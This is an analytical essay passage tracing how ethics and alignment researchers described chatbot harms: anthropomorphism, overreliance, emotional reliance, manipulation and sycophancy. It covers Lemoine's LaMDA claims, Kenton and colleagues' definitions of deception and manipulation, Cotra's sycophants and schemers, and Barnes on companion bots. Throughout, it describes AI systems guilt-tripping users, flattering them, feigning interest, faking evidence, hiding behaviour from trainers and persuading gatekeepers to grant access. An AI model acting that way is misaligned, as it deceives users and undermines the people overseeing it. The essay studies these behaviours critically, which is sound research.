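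The chapter's best example is an app that promises to tag photographs automatically. A new user expects it to work as a person would. It finds most of the pictures of a particular friend but misses some in which she has her back to the camera. This surprises the user, because people can usually recognise their friends from behind. Someone who thinks of a machine as a sort of person will look for the mistakes a person would make and miss those specific to the machine. Anthropomorphism can therefore lead to overreliance in a second way, through beliefs about the machine's competence, even if the user feels no warmth towards it.

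The group also considered whether a chatbot should call itself "I". The word helps people see that they can simply talk to the system, but it also leads them to expect near-perfect command of language, which the product "may not be able to pull off yet". Voice assistants of the time soon exposed their limits by misunderstanding requests. A more fluent chatbot exposes its limits less often, so the same "I" could mislead people for longer.

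PAIR's main remedy was for designers to make it extremely clear to users of any age, education or ability that the product is not human. This disclosure would help someone who was confused about what they were talking to, but it would not have helped Weizenbaum's secretary, who already knew she was talking to a program.

Microsoft gave its teams a procedure for imagining harm, called harms modelling. The head of its Ethics & Society organisation announced it in *Responsible innovation*, which is undated but can be no older than November 2019, the date of a photograph in it. Harms modelling was based on threat modelling, in which software engineers look for places where an attacker could break in. *Responsible innovation* describes the method as "more of an art than science".

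In the exercise from Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, a team lists who might be affected, then completes template sentences for four situations: intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. For the man with stomach pains, the sentence about system error might read, "If the chatbot failed to function properly when used for health questions, then a user could experience a delay in treatment." Emotional reliance belongs under intended use because a companion chatbot can cause it while working as designed, so a team that considered only system errors and misuse would miss it.

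In a sample assessment, Microsoft rated the potential for manipulation and for emotional or psychological distress as high, and the potential for physical damage as low. The sample names these categories without explaining them, and has no entry for overreliance or anthropomorphism. *List of Harms*, a later adaptation of the framework by other writers, is more specific. Under "misguided trust in automation", it gives the example of people relying on a chatbot instead of a trained professional for relationship advice or mental health counselling. It also lists addiction to a recommendation system that developers have optimised for prolonged use. The page cites a paper from June 2022, so it is weak evidence of what Microsoft had foreseen, but it shows that the framework could lead people to identify these harms.

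In *Overreliance on AI*, Microsoft researchers Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) reviewed about 60 papers from several fields on how overreliance happens, how to measure it and how to reduce it. Their concern was human oversight and had little to do with loneliness or human-like machines. Policymakers wanted people to oversee AI systems, which made users the last safeguard against the systems' failures, but users who accept wrong answers don't catch those failures.

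In a follow-up on generative AI, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) reported that first-person expressions of uncertainty help reduce overreliance. A chatbot that says "I'm not sure" sounds more like a person than one that prints a confidence score. DeepMind's team had proposed filtering out a chatbot's references to a "self", but a blunt filter would also remove these expressions of uncertainty. Passi and colleagues added that such strategies can instead increase overreliance, so developers need to test them in the product itself.

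### LaMDA and Blake Lemoine

In January 2022, Google researchers published a paper on their conversational model, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan and colleagues, 2022). They had trained it partly on people's ratings of whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting, and they used a separate safety score to screen out unsafe replies. The model could also play a character, as in a demonstration where it spoke as Mount Everest, starting from a greeting that introduced the mountain and invited questions.

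Near the end of the paper, the researchers noted that people might talk to such systems without knowing they were artificial, or might ascribe a personality to them. Either could let the technology deceive or manipulate people, whether or not anyone intended it. The researchers called for more work on the problem. The warning takes up a few sentences, and the rest of the paper is about making conversation with a machine better and more engaging.

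Five months later Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said that LaMDA was sentient. He worked in the company's Responsible AI organisation and had been testing whether the model would produce discriminatory or hateful speech. The Washington Post reported his claim on 11 June 2022. By then Google had reviewed the claim, rejected it and put him on paid leave. Google dismissed him in July, saying he had broken its employment and data security policies.

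Lemoine published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Early on, he told it that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA answered yes and added that it was a person. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no and described itself as a dialogue agent. Lemoine said LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear because she had never treated it like a person.

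Lemoine's explanation applies at least as well to his own conversation. If the model's answers about itself changed with the expectations of the person asking, then neither answer was good evidence of what the model was. Lemoine had encountered something like the yea-sayer effect, on a question whose answer nobody could check, and he noticed it only when the model's answer contradicted his view.

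Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team and worked together on the stochastic parrots paper, wrote in the Post that they had warned Google this could happen. They had a fair point, since they had published the warning more than a year earlier and it fits the case well, though a single engineer's case doesn't show how often people form such beliefs. Lemoine also differs from the people in most of the earlier research because he came to believe the machine was conscious, argued for that belief in public and lost his job. Weizenbaum's secretary, by contrast, responded to a machine socially but, as far as anyone knows, didn't believe it was conscious.

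### Which harms each text covered

The last of these texts, *Sociotechnical Harms*, appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Shelby and colleagues (2022), mostly at Google, reviewed 172 research papers and sorted the harms in them into five themes. They mentioned emotional manipulation under one theme, interpersonal harm, which also included lost privacy, lost control and damage to health and well-being. Because they organised what computing researchers had already written, a harm that few had studied was unlikely to feature prominently.

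In the table, "explains" means that a text gives a cause or a worked example of a harm, and "mentions" means that it does little more than name the harm. Only Dinan and colleagues explained emotional reliance or anything like sycophancy.

| Text | Date | Team | Explains | Only mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google PAIR, guidebook extracts | 2019 | Google | Overreliance | |
| Microsoft, sample harms assessment | Undated | Microsoft | | Manipulation |
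| Bender and colleagues | March 2021 | University of Washington and others | Anthropomorphism, overreliance | Manipulation, by people using a model |
| Dinan and colleagues | July 2021 | Facebook and universities | Overreliance, emotional reliance, sycophancy-like agreement | Anthropomorphism |
| Bommasani and colleagues, chapter on misuse | August 2021 | Stanford | Manipulation, by people using a model | |
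| Google PAIR, chapter on mental models | Undated; quoted by December 2021 | Google | Anthropomorphism, overreliance | |
| Thoppilan and colleagues | January 2022 | Google | | Anthropomorphism, manipulation |
| Passi and Vorvoreanu | 2022 | Microsoft | Overreliance | |
| Shelby and colleagues | October 2022 | Mostly Google | | Manipulation |

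## Which of these harms had alignment researchers already described?

Alignment researchers described manipulation by machines well before DeepMind published its taxonomy, and the taxonomy borrowed from their work. They also foresaw that a system trained on human approval might learn to please people instead of helping them. Ethics and industry teams described overreliance and emotional reliance before alignment researchers did, in one case by only a few months. Ethics researchers who wrote about a harmful chatbot focused mostly on its users or the people it might demean, while alignment researchers worried more about whether a society could still reason well and whether people could still control their machines.

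### Deception without intent

Zachary Kenton and five DeepMind colleagues posted *Alignment of Language Agents* nine months before the taxonomy. One of them, Laura Weidinger, went on to lead the taxonomy. They wanted definitions that people could apply without first deciding whether a machine has beliefs or intentions. For deception they found one in biology, in a 2005 book by Searcy and Nowicki on how animals signal to each other. In their adapted version, a system deceives a person if three things are true:

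1. The person registers something, Y, from the system. Y can be a silence, if the system withholds a signal.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and that would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is false.

The biologists had left out silences because most of the animals they studied had no reason to cooperate. People expect an assistant to cooperate, so Kenton and colleagues included silences.

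Here, a response "benefits" the system if it improves the system's score on the objective developers trained it to pursue. The researchers also allowed for a system that had learned some other goal, which an observer would have to infer from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The negotiating program from Facebook and Georgia Tech fits the definition well, because it gained points by feigning interest in items that were worth nothing to it.

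The man with stomach pains is a harder case. Suppose he is relieved to hear that stress is the likely cause and rates the answer highly, and the developers trained the chatbot on ratings like his. His response then benefits the system, and it would be appropriate if the answer were true. If the pains have another cause, the chatbot has deceived him. But if nothing in its training rewarded that kind of response, the same false answer is only an error. Kenton and colleagues wanted to distinguish deception from error because errors have many causes, including chance, whereas developers choose the training objective and could stop rewarding deception. Their definition also counts white lies as deception, even when they help the person who hears them.

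Other researchers have also defined AI deception without reference to intent. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) names several and points out that this definition avoids claims about a machine's mind, but may also mean giving up useful tools for analysing what the machine is doing.

### A chatbot that asks its user to stay

Manipulation was harder to define because philosophers disagree about what it is. Some say that it bypasses a person's reasoning. Others treat it as a kind of trickery that leaves the person with a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and others as pressure. Each account misses cases that another one catches, so Kenton and colleagues accepted all three. On their definition, a system's communication is manipulative if:

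1. The person registers something from the system.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system.
3. The response has at least one of these causes: the person's rational deliberation has been bypassed, the person has adopted a faulty mental state, or the person faces a cost from the system for not doing what it says.

Their examples are tactics that people also use in bad relationships. The system might win someone over with praise or superficial sympathy, make them feel guilty, make them doubt their own judgement, suggest that their friends would disapprove, or threaten to stop interacting with them. That threat works only on someone who already values the chatbot's company.

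In the earlier example, a chatbot hears that a man is going to ring his sister and replies that it will be lonely without him. He feels guilty, stays for another half hour and misses the call. He has registered the reply and responded to it, and if the program will not miss him, his guilt rests on a false belief, which is a faulty mental state. The remaining condition is that his staying benefits the chatbot, which nobody could tell from the conversation alone. If the developers rewarded long conversations, the training favoured his staying, and the reply was manipulative. If they trained the model only to predict text, it may have learned the line from a novel, and his staying improved no score. The reply would then be an error, though its effect on him was the same.

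A failed attempt doesn't count either. If he ignores the plea and rings his sister, his response doesn't benefit the chatbot, however unpleasant the plea was. The definition also doesn't easily fit a line that a company's writers script to sell subscriptions, because the company benefits and the program has no trained objective. Kenton and colleagues considered only systems that learn from data and harms that the designers did not intend. This is a serious limitation for companion products, since a company may welcome the long conversations its chatbot obtains.

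The definition also includes some pleading that most people would approve of. If the man has said he wants to die, and a chatbot trained for long conversations frightens him into staying until a crisis line answers, that counts as manipulation even if it saves his life. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to know about every such case before deciding which were wrong. They admitted the definition might be too broad, since it could cover a joke or a story with a plot twist.

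Alignment researchers had two particular worries about manipulation. The first was that a system might tamper with its feedback. If people's judgements determine its reward, it can score better by influencing the judges instead of improving its answers. Kenton and colleagues suggested having someone outside the conversation do the judging. That could help with a chatbot that seems lonely, because a stranger reading the transcript has no reason to feel guilty. The second worry was that a system confined to text might persuade a human gatekeeper to give it internet access or control of physical equipment. Kenton and colleagues traced this idea to Yudkowsky in 2002 and Armstrong and colleagues in 2012, so alignment writers had been thinking about persuasive machines for almost two decades.

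Both worries are about human control of AI. The researchers discussed individual users separately, in the part of the paper on harmful content, where they warned that a model might give dangerous guidance to "troubled users". Their example, which DeepMind's taxonomy later used, was a test of GPT-3 as a medical chatbot. They did not treat it as manipulation.

### Persuasion and a society's reasoning

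In March 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, an essay about manipulation that nobody plans. He wrote that if you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work. You cannot use trial and error to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because you cannot quickly measure whether he got it right. Machine learning is very good at tasks that can be solved by trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they care about.

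Christiano applied this to whole institutions. Companies pursuing profit would eventually manipulate their customers. Police forces would raise people's reported sense of security by hiding their own failures. Human reasoning would gradually lose out to manipulation that improved by trial and error, and people would lose the ability to steer their society, possibly without any moment at which everyone noticed. In this account, the harm to society's reasoning comes first and leads to the loss of human control. Christiano offered an argument but no experiments. He also granted that in the short term these forces would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, which makes his prediction hard to check early.

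In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) was more concerned with how people would use AI on each other. He listed programs that analyse an audience, choose its news or coach a persuader during a conversation. He also imagined chatbots with millions of daily users, which companies would keep adjusting to hold users' attention and could later retrain to change their opinions. His example was Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft had developed. He feared that ideologies would spread more easily and become harder to leave, partly because believers would use the tools on themselves.

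Kokotajlo expected the damage to be gradual and fairly small, but he thought it mattered because a society that reasons slightly worse is also slightly worse at noticing dangers, including those from AI. He gave a 5 per cent chance that this problem was more important than traditional alignment. In his essay, the main concern about someone who talks to a chatbot every evening is that it could change their beliefs, and the habit itself is not the harm.

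In *Truthful AI* (October 2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues looked at falsehood as a means of persuasion. They imagined a sales system that picks whichever statement is most likely to lead to a sale, and a single such system telling personalised lies to millions of people. They called a false statement a lie if it was selected to benefit the speaker with little or no regard for truth and, like Kenton and colleagues, didn't require an intention to deceive.

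Evans and colleagues proposed judging AI systems by whether their statements are true, not by whether the systems believe them. A rule that a system must say only what it believes would reward it for coming to believe useful falsehoods. Since no system can always be right, they proposed that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An evaluator could apply this standard to the chatbot's answer about stress without showing that the chatbot meant to mislead the man or that he came to any harm. They preferred it because tracing the harm from a statement takes a lot of work and people often don't know they have been deceived.

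The standard would protect individual users and what the researchers called public epistemics, meaning how well a society forms its beliefs. But it covers only some kinds of manipulation. It might stop a chatbot from claiming to be lonely, but it doesn't cover questions such as "Are you really going already?", which could make the man feel just as guilty.

### Pleasing people instead of helping them

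Christiano's essay also contains an early account of why a machine might become sycophantic. In his pairs of easy and hard goals, reducing his feeling of uncertainty is easier than increasing his knowledge, and improving his reported satisfaction is easier than helping him live a good life. The answer about stress reduces a user's feeling of uncertainty without increasing the user's knowledge. Christiano did not mention chatbots here, but anyone who trains one on users' satisfaction faces the problem he described.

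Cotra (2021) supplied the word "sycophants" that September in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. The essay imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child cannot check references and can judge applicants only by how they behave. "Saints" want to help. "Sycophants" will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions, and "schemers" have plans of their own and behave well until they have the job. Developers are in the child's position if they train a model more capable than themselves by rewarding behaviour that looks good.

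Cotra's examples of sycophantic models go beyond flattery. A financial adviser model that customers reward for high returns might put their money into Ponzi schemes. A biotechnology model might secretly release pathogens to produce the cures quickly, and a journalism model might invent stories and fake the evidence for them. The adviser harms individual customers, but Cotra's main concern was harm to human control, with people handing over important decisions to systems that had learned to make everything look fine.

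Cotra thought that punishing the bad behaviour after discovering it could correct the model or could simply teach it to hide the behaviour, and that developers might be unable to tell which had happened. She reported that researchers disagreed about how likely all this was. Optimists expected that a model rewarded for honesty on questions people can check would probably also be honest on the ones they can't. Whether they are right matters because people most need a chatbot's help with questions they can't easily settle themselves.

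Dinan and colleagues imagined an endlessly agreeable companion two months before Cotra's essay. They were writing about ordinary chatbot users while she was writing about the training process, and neither text connected the two subjects.

In December, Askell and colleagues came closer to describing harm to an individual user. They wrote in an appendix that a helpful assistant tries to do what is in people's best interests, and that being honest or helpful sometimes means saying something that hurts a person's feelings. By that standard, the assistant should tell the man he needs a doctor, but preference training can reward a comforting answer instead.

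The same appendix leaves open whether an aligned system should follow people's preferences, the preferences they would have on reflection, or their well-being. This choice matters for emotional reliance, because if someone prefers talking to a chatbot every night to seeing his friends, only the second and third standards give a reason to object. Askell and colleagues also considered adding a term for human control, "handleable", to "helpful, honest, and harmless". It would have described an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people meant them.

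### Companions and assistants

Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) discusses chatbot users more than any other alignment text. It draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas. Barnes cited *Truthful AI*, so she finished the essay no earlier than October, and other people were linking to it by New Year's Day 2022. It therefore appeared at about the same time as DeepMind's taxonomy, and it is unclear which came first.

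Barnes thought the evidence for mass persuasion was weak, because political canvassing seemed to have small effects and evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in a short encounter with a stranger. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but a human persuader can spend only so many hours with each person, a limit that an AI system doesn't have.

A "companion bot" is a persona designed for one particular person, who can talk to it as much as they like. Barnes counts the bot as successful if, after some months, the person has at least an even chance of forming an emotional bond with it and wanting to continue. A successful bot would influence the person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, but whoever controlled the bot would choose the opinions.

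An "assistant bot" gains trust by being useful. It is right about everyday matters that the person can check, and it sounds wise, so the person starts to believe it over their friends on matters they can't check. This explains overreliance better than DeepMind's argument about human-like language, because it doesn't assume that people infer accuracy from warmth. The user has real evidence that the assistant is reliable, but generalizes too far from it. Someone whose chatbot has been right about recipes and train times might reasonably, but wrongly, trust it about stomach pains.

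Barnes gave each kind of bot a 30 per cent chance of being technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She called these estimates "very made-up numbers".

Barnes also discussed existing products. She wrote that the company behind the companion app Replika had misled users about how much the model could learn, used guilt to keep them talking and turned the conversation into a kind of game. Some users advised others to close the app when they weren't using it, because their Replika had said it suffered when left alone. Barnes warned that these users might not be typical. Dinan and colleagues had discussed only an imaginary companion, so on this point the alignment essay was closer to real users' experience.

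In the essay, Barnes also expected that training chatbots on simple customer feedback would make them sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear, even if nobody set out to build a persuasive machine. On a controversial subject, an assistant would get the best ratings by making a strong case for the user's existing view and a weak one for the other side. She advised developers not to train models on such feedback. In the scenario she considered most likely, people would discuss banning guilt-tripping by companion bots, but no enforceable ban would follow.

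All five harms appear in the essay, but mostly as ways for opinions to spread. Barnes worried about users' attachment mainly because someone could exploit it to entrench an ideology. She guessed that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as serious as the usual alignment failures, in which people lose control of a powerful system.

### Who named each harm first

The table gives the earliest text from each community among those discussed so far. In 1966, Weizenbaum had already written about how readily people credit a machine with understanding, so neither community discovered that problem.

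| Harm | Alignment writing | Ethics and industry writing | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Kenton and colleagues, March 2021, in passing | Bender and colleagues, March 2021 | Ethics |
| Overreliance | Kenton and colleagues, March 2021, in passing | Google PAIR, 2019 | Industry |
| Manipulation by a system | Christiano, March 2019 | DeepMind's taxonomy, December 2021 | Alignment |
| Emotional reliance | Barnes, late 2021 | Dinan and colleagues, July 2021 | Ethics |
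| Sycophancy | Christiano, March 2019, on the cause | Dinan and colleagues, July 2021, on chatbots | Both, in different forms |

Kenton and colleagues cited the Bender paper, so it was available before they finished their own, though both seem to have raised anthropomorphism at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues mentioned undue trust in systems that people could mistake for humans only in a list of issues they were leaving aside. Google's advice on misplaced trust was almost two years old by then.

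The case that alignment researchers described a harm first is strongest for manipulation. Microsoft's undated sample assessment might be older than *Alignment of Language Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, but it only names the harm, while their paper defines it. DeepMind's taxonomy drew on their work, so in this case alignment research influenced ethics research. Despite this early definition, the speaker in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, an undated talk that refers to reported suicides, still describes AI's influence on people as under-researched in AI safety and alignment.

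Whether alignment researchers had already named sycophancy depends on what counts as naming it. Christiano explained why optimising for people's reported satisfaction could fail them, Dinan and colleagues described a chatbot that failed people in this way, and Cotra introduced the word "sycophancy" into this discussion.

Ethics researchers described emotional reliance a few months before alignment researchers did, but only in a short passage about an imaginary product. The best-known ethics list, DeepMind's, had no entry for it. By the end of 2021, Barnes had explained more than the ethics researchers had about how people might become attached to a chatbot and what a company could do with that attachment.

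## Why did alignment research leave some of these harms outside its agenda?

In 2021 alignment researchers wrote a lot about manipulation, and some foresaw sycophancy, but most said little about users who trusted a chatbot too much or became attached to it. One reason is that they defined their subject as mistakes by designers. They also expected systems that only produce text to do limited harm, and they had little experience studying users. Other writers have blamed the field's focus on human extinction, or its distance from AI ethics. That distance doesn't explain the omission well at DeepMind, where four of the six people who wrote the company's alignment paper also worked on its taxonomy.

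### Whose mistake counts

DeepMind's *Alignment of Language Agents* covered only direct, unintended harms that result from "a fault made by the system's designers". It explicitly set aside seven issues: malicious use, users misunderstanding an output, benefits going mostly to wealthier countries, worse performance for some speakers, the difficulty of deciding what an ideal answer is, undue trust, and lost jobs. It described these issues as important and its own work as complementary to research on them.

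This focus on designers goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper described an accident as a case in which a designer has an objective in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected, and it sorted safety problems by where in the design process the mistake occurred. This division is practical because engineers can correct a badly chosen objective but have less control over what people do with a system that works as intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) paired three of these problems with one real case each and looked for aspects of the case that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

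A user's misplaced trust is hard to separate from a designer's mistake. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the man with stomach pains that stress is the cause, and he cancels his appointment because it sounded sympathetic and confident. Under the DeepMind researchers' division, the wrong answer may be an alignment problem, while his trust in it belongs to a different field. But training probably also produced the sympathetic manner that helped persuade him.

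Kenton and colleagues used "misspecification" broadly, for any gap between what designers intend and what they build, whether it comes from the data, the training process or a failure to plan for unfamiliar situations. A language model learns from human writing, in which people who write "I'm so sorry" often are sorry. If the developers wanted a system that didn't claim to have feelings, the data did not reflect that aim, and the man's trust is partly a result of misspecification. The same is true if they wanted accurate answers but preference training taught the model to give warm ones.

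The distinction holds up better when the company intends the chatbot's manner. A company that wants its companion chatbot to sound loving, and gets one that does, has not misspecified anything. The same words to the same lonely man would therefore be an alignment problem only if the company had not intended them. That is an odd way to decide which harms deserve study, since companion products probably sound loving by design more often than by accident.

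Restricting the subject to "direct" harms does not exclude overreliance either. Overreliance depends on what the user does, but so do deception and manipulation, which by the paper's definitions occur only if people respond to the system.

Both groups of researchers had ideas that could have covered the missing harms. Amodei and colleagues wrote about negative side effects, using the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box. A chatbot trained only to keep conversations pleasant might similarly damage a user's friendships. Kenton and colleagues discussed several possible aims for an aligned system, including following a person's instructions, satisfying their preferences, improving their well-being, and respecting a society's values. If the aim is the user's well-being, a companion chatbot that leaves him friendless is misaligned, whatever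 the company intended. The narrower definition was therefore a choice, though the researchers' reasons for it are less clear than what it excluded.

### Systems that only talk

Alignment research may have left out some of these harms partly because systems that only talk to people seemed fairly safe. Amodei and colleagues expected safety problems to grow as AI systems became more autonomous. They thought systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically had "relatively limited potential to cause harm". They contrasted these with machines that control industrial processes, which can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

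This reasoning assumes that people will check the recommendations they receive. Overreliance occurs when they don't, as with the participant who took Siri's alarm as permission to drink. The claim was more reasonable in 2016, though, when speech systems could not hold a long conversation about someone's health.

Amodei and colleagues, who made this estimate, were not preoccupied with extinction. They argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. They also said they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and security.

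Kenton and colleagues suspected that researchers had paid little attention to systems that produce only text because of this low estimate, which they disputed. They argued that language could be dangerous, citing harmful content, deception and manipulation, but they did not make a similar case about misplaced trust.

Other alignment researchers did set their priorities by the worst possible outcome. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on threats to humanity's survival, acknowledges in its preface that it neglects many other safety and social issues. The researchers did not argue that existential safety should override other ethical priorities, and they expected many of the agenda's principles to have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics. Even Barnes, who wrote about users' attachment to chatbots, considered persuasion much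 less serious than the usual alignment failures. A researcher who ranked problems this way would probably have ranked one man's loneliness below persuasion.

Weidinger and colleagues also limited the scope of their taxonomy, excluding risks that they expected to depend on capabilities several years away and risks that depended on superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people in almost every respect. For some of these, they referred readers to work on existential risk and AI safety. One of the two works they cited there was *Alignment of Language Agents*, in which Kenton and colleagues had said that they were considering current systems and the risks those systems already posed, so the two subjects were closer than the citation suggests.

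Neither paper dealt with attachment to a companion chatbot that works as its maker intended. The taxonomy covered conversational agents in general and mentioned companionship agents as a possible product of language models, but it did not list emotional reliance as a risk. The alignment paper limited its scope to harms that came from a designer's mistake.

If a focus on catastrophe had pushed this topic off the agenda, we would expect safety researchers with no interest in catastrophe to have studied everyday trust. We can check this with *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which reviewed 383 AI safety papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found them by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and following references from 11 influential papers. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when an image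 classifier fails on a distorted picture. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

None of the eight types is misplaced trust or attachment, so these harms were not a major category even in the ordinary technical safety work that made up most of the sample. This counts against the idea that fear of extinction was the main reason alignment research left them out.

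The evidence is limited. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh built on an earlier DeepMind scheme that groups risks by technical source, so a paper on overreliance might have ended up under another heading, such as lack of monitoring. They also dropped papers that were too specific to one application, and did not cover the online forums where much alignment writing appears. When they mapped which words occurred together in the papers' titles and abstracts, trust did appear among the human and social concerns. It may have been a common reason for doing safety research without being what researchers studied.

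### Evidence that requires people

Researchers cannot find overreliance by reading a chatbot's answers, because it lies in how people use them. To study emotional reliance, they need to follow the same people for months and ideally compare them with similar people who do not use the chatbot. Few people in 2021 had used a fluent chatbot for that long, and the taxonomy labelled overreliance an anticipated harm.

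Weidinger and colleagues said that the usual methods for evaluating language models were not enough, and called for more research on how people interact with powerful chatbots. They also wanted ethnographic work, in which researchers observe people using a technology in its normal setting, and cited a study of crime-prediction software in the New Delhi police as an example.

Bias was much easier to document. In one test the taxonomy team cited, GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases. Anyone with access to the model could run such a test in an afternoon without recruiting users.

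Engineers also had trouble turning concerns about users into something they could train a model to do. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint from the safety side, which they call the scoping argument, that ethics researchers often make recommendations too general to build into a model. "Don't let people become isolated" is an example. Preference training scores individual answers, and kind, accurate answers could each deserve a high score even if the person who reads them every night has stopped seeing family.

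These difficulties explain why there were few experiments, but not why alignment researchers wrote so much more about manipulation than about trust. Kenton and colleagues said that work on measuring manipulation by AI systems was at an early stage, and that nobody had investigated it for systems like theirs. They still defined manipulation, and discussed future systems whose details they did not know. They could have written a few pages of informed speculation about trust too.

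Alignment researchers could have studied overreliance. Askell and colleagues were already asking people which of two answers they preferred. Planting a mistake in an answer and seeing who accepted it would have required a different experiment, but not a vastly harder one. Alignment laboratories also had the models that specialists in human-computer interaction lacked. Emotional reliance would have been much harder to study in practice, because no single session could have revealed it.

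Researchers on the ethics side faced the same obstacles and also concentrated on other harms. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers on the risks and harms of large models, published between 2018 and 2023. Harm to individuals from bias and prejudice appeared in 71 papers (42.5 per cent), while harm to individuals from overdependence on chatbots and similar systems appeared in 11 (6.6 per cent).

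Domínguez Hernández and colleagues began by extracting keywords from abstracts, so they may have missed papers that discussed overdependence only briefly. They also warned that a low count did not mean researchers thought an issue irrelevant. Even so, the gap is large. Alignment research was not the only field to give these harms little space, and the need to study people over time explains this in both fields better than anything specific to alignment.

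### How separate were the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller favour a social explanation. They argue that safety and ethics researchers rarely work together because they have separate institutions, conferences and funding. To test this, they searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as safety or ethics if it matched terms from only one list, and as mixed if it matched both. They classified authors similarly, based on their papers.

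Among authors with at least two papers, the study reports that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties joined people in the same field. However, it classed 51 per cent of these authors as mixed, meaning that they had published on both safety and ethics or on the overlap between them. It also reports that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties stayed within the field. These two figures produce the overall 83.1 per cent if every tie joined two people labelled either safety or ethics. The calculation therefore seems either to omit the mixed authors or to assign each of them to a side. Both methods would make the fields look more separate than they were.

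The researchers also looked at chains of co-authors linking the two fields. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Chloe, then Ana is two steps from Chloe. They compared the real network with versions in which the safety and ethics labels were randomly shuffled.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
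| Shortest chains between the fields that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller write in their summary that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results give a similar figure for authors instead. They take this concentration as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. However, the figure is almost as high when the labels are random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people have a great many co-authors.

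The last row is better evidence of separation, because safety and ethics researchers were further apart than chance would predict. But ethics researchers were also loosely connected to each other. Only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, a lower share than for pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher.

The study also omits many relevant texts. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, including *Alignment of Language Agents* and the first version of the taxonomy, and did not cover the forums where alignment researchers posted essays. The terms printed with the paper include "strategic manipulation" and "attention economy", but not anthropomorphism, overreliance or sycophancy. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship does not show who reads whom. Kenton and colleagues had read the stochastic parrots paper, and when they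 set undue trust aside, they cited earlier work on people mistaking machines for humans.

Funding might matter more than contact. If funders paid for work on catastrophic risk but not for studies of chatbot users, alignment researchers had a good reason to leave those users to others. Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding streams and say that effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, strongly influenced AI safety by treating existential risk as a moral priority, but they give no funding figures. Supporting this explanation would require comparing what funders asked for in 2021 and 2022 with what researchers proposed. The funding explanation also fits DeepMind badly, because researchers at the company wrote both papers.

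### The dispute over priorities

Critics of AI safety often argue that talk of human extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Both critics and defenders call this the distraction argument. Gebru, one of the stochastic parrots researchers, has made it, as did a 2023 editorial in Nature. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues apply a version of it to international policy, where they think speculative risks have crowded out evidence of real ones. Applied to chatbots, the argument would be that alignment researchers spent time on imagined takeovers that they could have spent studying lonely users.

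In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), philosophers and other researchers broke down the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms into steps and tested them. One step is that talk of existential risk leads politicians to neglect present harms. Against this, they pointed out that California's governor had signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one focused on catastrophic risk. They also cited a 2023 analysis which found that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations working on it had held steady or grown. They concluded that the claims behind the distraction argument were largely unsupported, though they granted that some trade-offs were possible.

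One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce existential risk, but that does not make the evidence wrong. The bigger problem is that most of the evidence concerns politics and public debate after ChatGPT. Attention to AI ethics as a whole could have grown while alignment researchers still ignored users' attachment. Even if the total budget is rising, a researcher who spends a year on one problem has less time for another.

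It therefore remains plausible that distraction explains how some individuals chose their work, but it explains less well why these harms received so little study. The papers that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed rarely discussed extreme risks, which appeared in only two of the 167 as a harm to individuals. Attention to extinction is evidently not why these papers seldom discussed overdependence.

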